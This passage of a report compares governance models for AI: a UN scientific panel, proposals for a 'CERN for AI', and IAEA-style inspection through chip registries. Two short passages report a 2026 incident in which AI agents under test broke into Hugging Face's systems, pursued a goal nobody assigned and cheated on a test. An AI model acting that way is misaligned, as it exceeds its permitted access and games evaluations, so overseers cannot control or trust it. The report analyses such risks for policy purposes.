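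Oweke recounts that developing countries in the negotiations wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries resisted any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules, so the panel's members have to write their own procedures for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. Member governments decide such rules in the IPCC and IPBES.

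The following comparison shows which features of the IPCC the two AI bodies kept.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its impacts and responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| People | Several hundred authors, under 195 governments | 96 experts in 2025, including nominees of 30 countries | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
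| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published work that the writers judge to be of high quality | Existing research |
| Governments' part in the text | Approve the outline and, line by line, the summary | Their nominees comment and may record dissent | No approval; the co-chairs hear their views up to twice a year |
| Interval | Five to eight years | About a year | One year, with briefs in between |

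Pouget and colleagues had advised a slow UN process that closely involved governments, alongside a fast independent one. The UN instead set up a second fast, independent process. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel covers more subjects and has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, which gives it a claim to legitimacy that the Safety Report lacks. Because it works at a distance from governments, it resembles the radiation committee more than the IPCC.

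The panel is less independent of companies. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story from July 2026, describes the members as independent of any government, institution or company, but according to Oweke, four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology firms. These four may know things that academics do not, and disclosing conflicts of interest is probably a sensible compromise, but readers cannot easily tell how the employers' interests affect the text.

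The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. Its central finding is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may find it is too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This standard makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it may exclude well-founded warnings on which experts are still divided. A fuller report is due in May 2027.

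The briefs allow the panel to respond to events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 September the panel published its first brief, which examined the incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports its main conclusions, that the agents had pursued a goal nobody assigned to them, cheating on a test, and that several layers of protection had failed at once. The IPCC could hardly have assessed an event within about two months. The panel could partly because OpenAI had disclosed what happened, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

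On the same day, several members criticised apocalyptic talk about AI, The Straits Times reported in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The IPCC built its reputation partly by making that distinction carefully and in public, and the full 2027 report will better show whether 40 people can do so in a year.

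The panel also has a less obvious audience for its findings than the IPCC had in 1990. It presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. Governments and others discuss cooperation there, and the co-chairs write a summary, but the participants are not negotiating a treaty. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will consult governments on shared priorities, and the UN General Assembly can then decide, in the session that opens that September, whether the panel should continue.

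## What would a CERN for AI be, and does the comparison hold?

Unlike scientific panels, which assess other people's research, CERN does its own, with machines that its member states buy together. People who call for a CERN for AI want governments to pool money for AI in a similar way, but they disagree about what the money should buy. Some want Europe to build systems that can compete with those of American companies. Others want one international body to develop the most advanced AI and everyone else to stop developing it.

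### How CERN began and how it works

Particle physicists use machines called accelerators to make particles collide at very high speeds, then study what comes out. Seeing smaller structures takes higher energies, which require larger accelerators. After the Second World War the leading accelerators were in the United States, and no European country could easily afford to match them. Niels Bohr and other scientists lobbied governments for a joint laboratory, according to a Chatham House analysis of the CERN model, and CERN was founded in 1954 under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

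CERN's convention limits it to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It may not work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or make them generally available.

CERN's members pay according to the programmes they join and their national income over the previous three years. The legal scholar Frazier explains in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that they have no guarantee CERN will spend the money in their own countries. Early on, members agreed to automatic annual increases because nobody could foresee what such a fast-moving field would need. Several closed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN. Some pay out of their foreign policy budgets, which politicians are less likely to cut. Greece stayed in through its debt crisis on a flexible payment plan.

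Each member sends two delegates to the CERN Council, one from government and one from science, but has a single vote however much it pays. The council can decide by majority, though it usually seeks consensus. It appoints a director-general, normally a physicist who already knows the organisation, for a single five-year term. Frazier thinks this simple structure has kept scientists largely in control of the research.

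In the 1980s the United States planned to build its own giant accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, without partners, at a cost of about $5 billion. CERN was working on a similar machine for nearly an eighth of the price, and in 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding the American project. Congress ended it a year later. CERN later built the Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade.

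Besides the price of accelerators and the lack of any commercial or military use for the results, CERN's history suggests three conditions for its success:

- Half a machine would have been useless.
- No private laboratory was ahead of CERN or bidding for its staff.
- The founders were a dozen European countries that trusted each other and agreed on what they wanted to find out.

Chatham House notes that governments have since used CERN as a model for organisations in astronomy and molecular biology. The design can therefore work in other fields, at least where members mainly want basic research.

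### Four proposals with one name

The best-known proposal is for a European laboratory. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned since 2018 for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research under the heading *CERN for AI*. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", to make Europe a global leader in AI innovation.

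In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that such an institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with computing power the most obvious expense. They counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024, and a larger share of its chips were new.

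*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that lets the EU run a research programme with governments and companies. The founding members would be EU and neighbouring states, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, train large general-purpose models, develop applications and improve hardware.

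The body that Petropoulos and colleagues propose is modelled more on ARPA, the American defence research agency, than on CERN. ARPA gives programme directors wide freedom to fund outside teams. The proposed body would combine such directors with in-house staff, who would do the work that needs tighter security. CERN is mainly a precedent for European governments paying for something together.

An international safety laboratory would study the most capable systems that companies build rather than try to build its own, as would the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues. According to Chatham House, its products might include tests of how well a model handles unexpected inputs, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting bias. Private companies have little reason to supply these to everyone. Governments would fund the laboratory, and researchers from countries without much computing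 power could take part. It would need its own data centre and, above all, access to the companies' models and training data.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has a more ambitious project in mind. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, proposes that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries should:

1. design and build highly secure chips and data centres;
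2. share their work on safety, and agree on how to develop more powerful AI and how much risk to accept;
3. pool computing power and technical knowledge to build AI well beyond human ability;
4. make versions of it available around the world.

Brundage chose this order because thieves could steal a powerful system from an insecure laboratory. He also wants the project to get far ahead of everyone else, so that it can take its time fixing safety problems. Companies that are level with each other risk losing their place if they stop to fix one. He wants power over the project spread widely, even though the computers are in few hands. High-stakes decisions might need approval from many parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them.

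In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Only their Multinational AGI Consortium would be allowed to do this work, and its member states would ban it everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The idea has a precedent in the 1946 American plan for an international nuclear monopoly. A proposal published by the Future of Life Institute (2024) combines a single facility for training frontier models with an inspection agency. Only countries that made a commitment others could check would be allowed to import large numbers of chips.

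| Proposal | Who pays | Who joins | What they build | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory | The EU, member governments and screened companies | European states and close partners | General-purpose models, applications and hardware | Members and companies that build on the research; the laboratory decides which models to release openly |
| International safety laboratory | Governments | Any willing country; companies grant access to their systems | Tests, auditing tools and a data centre for research | Everyone |
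| Brundage's pooled project | Governments and companies | A small coalition that grows | Secure data centres, then AI beyond human ability | Everyone to some degree, with freer access to weaker versions |
| Monopoly on advanced AI | Member governments | States that accept the ban on outside work | One facility for all frontier development | Members, under supervision |

These aims conflict. A European laboratory would add a competitor, and the monopoly would shut that competitor down. The safety laboratory would leave the companies in place, while Brundage expects his project to overtake any company that stays outside. When a minister endorses a CERN for AI, listeners can take it to mean whichever version they already favour, so a researcher who supported the idea for safety reasons may end up with a laboratory whose main purpose is to catch up with OpenAI. Brundage admits that the term could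 refer to many things and is unsure whether to keep using it.

### Could governments afford it?

CERN's members together pay it a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more than in 2025. Their total planned investment, not all of which is for AI, is about $2 billion a day, more than CERN receives from its members in a year. The budget that Juijn and colleagues suggested for a European laboratory is several times CERN's income, but only about 2 per cent of what the four companies plan to invest in the same period.

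AI is expensive enough to give governments a reason to pool money, as particle physics was. But governments had to pay for accelerators because nobody else would, whereas private investors are already paying for AI. A public laboratory that trained frontier models would have to keep up with their spending.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest competitor will not necessarily win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders in early 2025 with far fewer resources, partly by using newer training methods that relied less on huge amounts of human writing. This is a fair answer to defeatism, but it weakens their other argument, that the investment is too large for any single European government or company. If a company of DeepSeek's size can compete, Europe may not need an institution on the scale of CERN. Both claims can hold only if the necessary budget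 is between DeepSeek's and Microsoft's, and nobody knows whether it is.

The equipment also differs. Countries that wanted a collider had to build it together because half of one is useless, but a smaller data centre still works. Chatham House sees an advantage in this, because a new institute could add chips much faster than CERN could dig a tunnel. However, a dissatisfied member could also withdraw its money and build something useful at home. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so members would have to keep paying for new ones, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008.

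A safety laboratory could be useful on a budget closer to CERN's, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

### Commercial value and secrecy

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN. It had enormous commercial value, but CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993. CERN's members had not joined to make money and had no agreed shares to dispute.

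Members of an AI laboratory would expect valuable results from the start. In their blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues count on income from licences and from renting out computing power, so somebody would have to decide which country's companies benefit. Brundage calls this a key question but leaves it open in his own plan. Frazier argues that having no commercial or military aims protected CERN from such disputes, and doubts that an AI body could exclude those aims from its mission as easily.

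Frazier also doubts that governments would hand over their best people and computers, as some of CERN's founders did. South Korea wants to be among the world's three leading AI powers, France has paid for national "champions", and the United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports to China. He also cites American law that keeps citizens of even a close ally, Japan, out of sensitive research that the United States sponsors. Most of his examples date from 2023 and 2024, but the rivalry has hardly faded since.

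AI's military value causes a harder problem, because CERN's members gave up little by banning military work. Brundage calls military use one of the parts he is least sure about. The project could stay civilian while governments negotiated separate limits on weapons, and its technology might help to detect violations. Or it could allow defensive military work and share the results widely so that no country gained an offensive advantage, but this would abandon one of CERN's defining rules.

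Openness would also be difficult to keep. Publishing measurements of particle collisions is harmless, but anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can run it without the developer's controls, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Brundage therefore wants the weights under the highest level of security, and he would test a rule that staff know only some of the project's technical methods, to limit what a leaker could reveal. He distinguishes this from secrecy about the project itself, and says outsiders should be able to see who can change a model's behaviour, staff should have safe ways to report false claims, and hired attackers should test the defences regularly. This might work, but the project would seem more like a weapons laboratory with good public oversight than like CERN.

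The safety laboratory could publish much more. Chatham House points out that some research on how models work internally may not need the latest models. Other studies do need them and might require a copy of a company's model, which would put the company's secrets at risk and give thieves another place to steal from.

### Companies ahead of governments

CERN brought the best physicists to the best machines, but the best machines for AI belong to companies. Chatham House warns that a public institute, like a scientific panel, would depend on those companies for information and would learn of problems late. The institute might also struggle to recruit, since many researchers want to work on the most capable models. Juijn and colleagues report that more than 13 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe leave for the United States, and that the top companies offer some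 people millions of dollars in shares.

Supporters expect that some researchers would prefer public work if it came with enough computing power. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist, hopes a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. The laboratory would probably need a reporting law like those in aerospace to get information, whereas CERN never needed one.

Brundage's plan depends on persuading the companies to join outright. He suggests that they might prefer a shared project to the harsh regulation or nationalisation that could follow if governments came to see them as reckless. Chipmakers could also sell to a project secure enough to satisfy export controls. These are stronger reasons for a company to want some agreement with governments than for the leading company to give up its lead. Brundage acknowledges that his plan assumes a willingness to take part that does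 not yet exist.

CERN's voting system may also help keep large companies from dominating the institute. Each state would have one vote and a scientist in its delegation, so no single interest could easily take over the council. But companies without votes can still influence a laboratory that relies on them for chips, models and staff.

### Who would trust whom?

Frazier's broadest objection is that CERN was founded at an unusual time, when governments were eager to build international institutions after the Second World War. CERN needed only a small group of countries with similar values, whereas an AI body would probably need many more countries, including rivals, as well as companies. The AI body's purpose would also be less clear. Physicists agreed on what a collider was for, even when they argued about its size. An AI laboratory might test companies' models, invent ways to make them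 safer or measure effects on society, and it could lose a member with each task it added.

Politics affects CERN, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The research could continue because Russia was not essential to it, but any body meant to control advanced AI would need both the United States and China.

One answer is to start small, as CERN did. Brundage's coalition would also grow from a few members. Starting small suits a European laboratory well, since its members already share a budget, courts and research programmes. Of the proposals, a European laboratory therefore best meets the condition of trust, but it would also have the least influence over American and Chinese companies.

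Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI would probably not work and that an IPCC for AI is more realistic. He still wants international research into AI's risks, because national programmes serve national aims. The planned public computing resource for American researchers, for example, was meant to keep the United States competitive as well as to support science. But a panel cannot do the international research he wants. Governments that want independent experiments on advanced models will need a laboratory, and his objections apply least to one that tests models without building them.

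### Does the idea distract from enforcement?

In 2026 some campaigners for binding limits on AI argued that a CERN for AI distracts from those limits. They think governments are most likely to pay for a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies but stays generations behind and does little for safety. In their view, a project that merged those companies and paused all other work would help far more, but the companies would refuse. They say a safety institute without legal powers could publish its findings, but the companies would ignore them. They would prefer a treaty that sets red lines, meaning things no developer may do, followed by an agency to inspect.

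Much depends on whether knowledge or enforcement is scarcer. Petropoulos and colleagues think knowledge is, and cite OpenAI's own statement that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, inspectors cannot check whether a company has done so, though they could still check whether it has obeyed a ban on building one. The campaigners' order of work therefore makes sense for bans, but rules that allow powerful AI under safe conditions depend on unfinished research.

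A shared laboratory and an inspection treaty can also support each other. Brundage's first step includes chips that report their location and carry unforgeable identifiers, which inspectors could use as well, and the Future of Life Institute proposal includes an inspection agency alongside the shared facility. The two may not compete for money either, because research ministries fund laboratories and diplomats negotiate treaties. But heads of government have limited attention, and announcing a new laboratory is easier than conceding on inspection. The campaigners have a good case against anyone who offers a European competitor as an answer to catastrophic risk, but a weak one against someone who wants it for Europe's economy.

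### What the European Commission has set up

Von der Leyen's idea has become several projects, of which RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, has the most official claim to the name "CERN for AI". *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), from the EU's researcher portal EURAXESS, describes it as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* puts the pilot's budget at €107 million and says a further €600 million would buy scientists access to large new computing centres.

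RAISE combines computing power, data, training and grants to help scientists use AI, and supports research on AI itself. Its purpose is close to CERN's, since it serves researchers and its results are mostly meant for general use. But it has no shared site or machine of its own, and its money comes from EU programmes rather than from a treaty that binds members to pay for decades. By June 2026 it was still in its pilot phase, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

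In autumn 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to do so. CERN itself joined with Mistral to develop a large AI model for physics. Researchers gain tools they could not otherwise afford, but partly from the companies whose dominance the original proposals were meant to reduce.

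The large computing centres are called AI gigafactories. In July 2026 the Commission began choosing who would build them, with up to seven planned at a total cost of more than €30 billion, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, which draws on European media. The total is similar to the budget that Juijn and colleagues proposed, but the money would be used quite differently. At most €10 billion would be public, and the Commission could commit only about €1 billion from its current budget. Private consortia would run the centres and sell most of the computing power, while public bodies would receive a share in proportion to what they paid. The first centres should open in mid-2028.

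In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission announced a competition to support one project in training a European frontier model. The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters, a measure of size, and the winner would get up to 2.5 per cent of the EU supercomputers' capacity for a year, according to the Portuguese science funder FCT. By Juijn and colleagues' 2024 count, that share would have been about 800 chips, though the network has grown since. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June with a plan for an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026). Open release is the part of this effort that most resembles CERN.

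A joint laboratory has taken longer. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative aims at "competitiveness, sovereignty and security". In February 2026, its planners had in mind a non-profit that would do research too early for companies to sell and help new firms grow out of it, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. They had not settled its funding, location or leadership. In April, the Commission gathered developers and investors for the forum it had announced in *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*.

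European countries have since agreed to create the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that will start with more than €1 billion and is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The starting sum is about what CERN spends in a year, and about 3 per cent of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary for three years. The laboratory most resembles CERN in that several countries will fund its research together. It differs in having private partners and in its stated purpose of reducing Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers.

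Some of CERN's founders gave up their national projects, but governments have shown less sign of doing so for AI. Ten countries want a gigafactory on their own territory, and France has signalled that it would rather build one alone.

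## Could AI be inspected as the IAEA inspects nuclear material?

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would need a way to check that everyone complied. A shared laboratory would not provide this, because it would not show them what happens in other countries' data centres. Most people who call for an IAEA for AI have such checks in mind, because the agency's inspectors have examined states' nuclear accounts since the early 1960s. Whether their method would work for AI depends on what an inspector could count, and on what other states would do if a state's numbers were wrong.

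### How nuclear safeguards work

Most IAEA inspections follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. The other members, now more than 180 states, agreed to forgo such weapons and put all their nuclear material under safeguards, and kept the right to civil nuclear technology. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.

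IAEA inspectors look for the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of either material within about a month if it has not been used in a reactor.

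Much of the work is bookkeeping. Each state declares its nuclear material and reports later changes to the agency. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the operators' records with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, and take samples for analysis. For each accounting period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

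A plant that starts the period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should end it with 110. If inspectors measure 109.7, they have to judge whether measurement error explains the missing 300 grams. At a plant that processes several tonnes a year, that error can exceed 8 kilograms, so the IAEA also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

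Checking a state's accounts cannot reveal material that it never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The stronger inspection powers introduced in 1997 were largely a response to that failure. In states that accept them, inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places and take swabs of dust, in which a laboratory can find single particles of enriched uranium.

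When a discrepancy remains, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a board of 35 member states. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency's own penalties are almost entirely limited to withdrawing technical help and suspending a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and each of the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons can veto these measures.

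The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only limited, voluntary inspection of their civil plants. The IAEA's record therefore mostly concerns countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI, and the IAEA offers little precedent for that.

### From OpenAI's statement to a treaty on chips

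In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for AI far more capable than people. The agency could inspect systems, audit them and restrict their deployment above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold could operate without such rules. The three expected that tracking compute and electricity use would help make the plan workable. Companies could adopt some of the requirements voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then write them into law.

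The statement was only a few paragraphs long and did not explain why a state would let the inspectors in. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge offers an answer in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would write standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help spread the benefits of AI. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as police it, so countries without an AI industry would have a reason to join.

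Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes would test new systems and compare methods, and governments would turn the shared methods into standards at international summits. The agency would at first only check whether companies had published the safety documents they had promised. It would then monitor chips remotely and, last, visit the largest data centres. He points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had a model agreement for the inspections it now carries out.

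Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, to give states a reason to comply. Countries that make the most advanced AI chips would sell large numbers of them only to states that the agency had found compliant, and a state that failed could qualify again later. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a state could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling them. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since it covers fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

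This gives the agency leverage over countries that import chips, but much less over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or China, which is trying to make its own. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to existing export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another, but it could not tell them what Chinese developers were doing.

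The plan also depends on chip-making countries being willing to withhold chips for the sake of safety. Belfield was writing in September 2024, when export controls had support from both American parties. The controls have since become a matter of trade bargaining, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Belfield also concedes that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement, just as many states resent the NPT for dividing the world into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

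### Chips in place of uranium

An inspector cannot tell how dangerous a trained AI system is by weighing it, so proposals for inspection usually track the chips used to train it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, including Belfield, explain why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to detect because they need a lot of power and cooling. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer. Chips can be counted, and their maximum speed is known. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

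AI chips have similar properties to uranium and the equipment used to enrich it, but may be easier to control because their production depends on fewer companies. According to Belfield, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies, located in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

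Each chip would have a unique identifier, and a registry would record who was responsible for it from the factory to the scrapyard. Auditors would visit a random selection of data centres to check that the chips were where the registry listed them. Between visits, they could send a chip a coded question and time the reply to estimate roughly how far away it was. Similar questions could show whether a chip was doing work its owner had not reported, without revealing what the work was. These checks would do for data centres roughly what seals and cameras do for a nuclear plant.

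However, chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Enriched uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can identify, and handling them leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. Chips have no such signature, so auditors have to see a chip or get a response from it. A chip that has finished training a dangerous system also looks the same as one that has been used all year for weather forecasting, so an inspector who arrives late would depend on records kept by the company or the chip.

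Trained models differ from nuclear material even more than the chips used to produce them do. A state that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less, so both parties' accounts change. A trained model is a file, so its owner still has it after giving someone a copy. An inspection agency could monitor every chip used to train a model and still not know how many copies existed a week later.

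### What an inspector would have to find

To see the size of the task, suppose an agreement requires every developer to declare any training run of more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at this level, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. This is about five times Belfield's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

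Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out nearly 10^15 operations a second at best, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If about a third of that speed is useful, each chip contributes some 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. 10^26 operations ÷ 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second ≈ 3 × 10^11 seconds of work by one chip.
2. 3 × 10^11 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 3.5 million chip-days.
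3. 3.5 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = 35,000 chips.

At eight chips to a server, about 35,000 chips fill about 4,400 servers. If each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 50 megawatts for more than three months. Such a building is far easier to find than 8 kilograms of plutonium metal, which takes up less than half a litre.

| | Nuclear material | A large training run |
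|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 10^26 operations |
| What the inspector looks for | Material that a few people could move | About 35,000 chips working for 100 days |
| Means of checking | Weighing, sampling, radiation detectors, seals and cameras | Chip registry, power use, records of computing work |
| Evidence afterwards | Radiation and particles that persist for years | Records, if anyone kept them |
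| The finished product | Material that is in one place at a time | A file that anyone who has it can copy |
| Does the amount change? | Hardly, because physics determines it | Yes, as chips and training methods improve |

Finding a large data centre is easier than establishing what it is used for, because large AI companies have many of them and use most for legitimate work. A company with a million comparable chips has 365 million chip-days available each year, and the training run in the example would use slightly less than 1 per cent of them. An annual account accurate to 1 per cent could therefore not rule out an undeclared run of that size. Nuclear accountants have the same problem at large plutonium plants, and they deal with it by monitoring the plant continuously as well as checking its books. An AI inspectorate would need monitoring inside data centres for the same reason.

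A compute threshold would also have to change over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold so that it affects only a few of the largest systems. But if today's most dangerous system could be trained next year with a tenth of the compute, a higher threshold would miss it. Lowering the threshold would bring in many smaller firms and universities, and the agency would have far more sites to watch.

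Under most proposals, a company that declared a large training run could proceed if the system then passed its safety tests, whereas an unexplained loss of plutonium might be a violation in itself. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether the system is safe as well as count the chips, and the science of testing such systems is still immature. A ban on training runs above some amount of compute would be much simpler to verify, though harder to negotiate.

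### The criticisms

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a Chatham House comment, that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling those materials physically stops a country from building one. They describe AI as essentially software, made for mass use across society, and think open-source releases make it even harder to contain. Writing in June 2023, they also doubted that there was any hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do.

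They would prefer national regulators to approve AI products in stages, as the American Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and to have an international body more like the IPCC. Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same month that the IAEA may not be the best model for regulating AI.

The point about software is right for a finished system but not for its training. Belfield replies that a training run needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. If earlier trends continued, he adds, the largest run of 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. He also thinks AI companies' heavy spending keeps the number of firms to inspect between five and ten. Belfield acknowledges that his argument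 holds only while the most dangerous systems need that much compute. Better training methods, or training spread across many sites, would weaken it.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, a later *Bulletin* article, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that chips are comparable to uranium because advanced AI and bombs both require a scarce physical input. They stress, however, that the comparison is limited because nuclear technology has a fairly clear boundary between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. AI has no equivalent boundary, because a system that helps chemists find new medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent.

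The boundary between civilian and military nuclear activity is somewhat less clear than these comparisons suggest. Some naval and research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and Iran has insisted for two decades that its enrichment is peaceful. But nuclear inspectors know which activities deserve suspicion, whereas at an AI data centre all the suspicious activities look like ordinary business.

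Klyman and Piliero also point to the private sector's role, counting 51 notable AI models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments. Nuclear inspectors deal with plants that governments own or license and usually guard closely. AI inspectors would deal with competing firms whose data centres contain their most valuable secrets. This is a serious difficulty, but other inspectorates have faced it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA's counterpart for chemical weapons, routinely inspects commercial chemical plants and has rules to protect their trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons, however, still has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed system of checks because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

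Because a published model cannot be recalled, Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limiting what states do with AI. They mention the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves, and suggest that states could similarly notify one another before large training runs. Such notices would still need some verification, since a promise to announce every large run is worth little if nobody can tell when a state breaks it. Their proposal could therefore use a modest version of the chip registry.

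Harm can also occur after training. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from systems that OpenAI had already trained and was testing. Inspectors who counted only large training runs would have had nothing to report until the attack was over. To prevent such an accident, they would have had to examine how the company isolated its tests from the internet. That is closer to the IAEA's work on reactor safety, where it advises and sets standards, than to its safeguards.

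### Baker's reply

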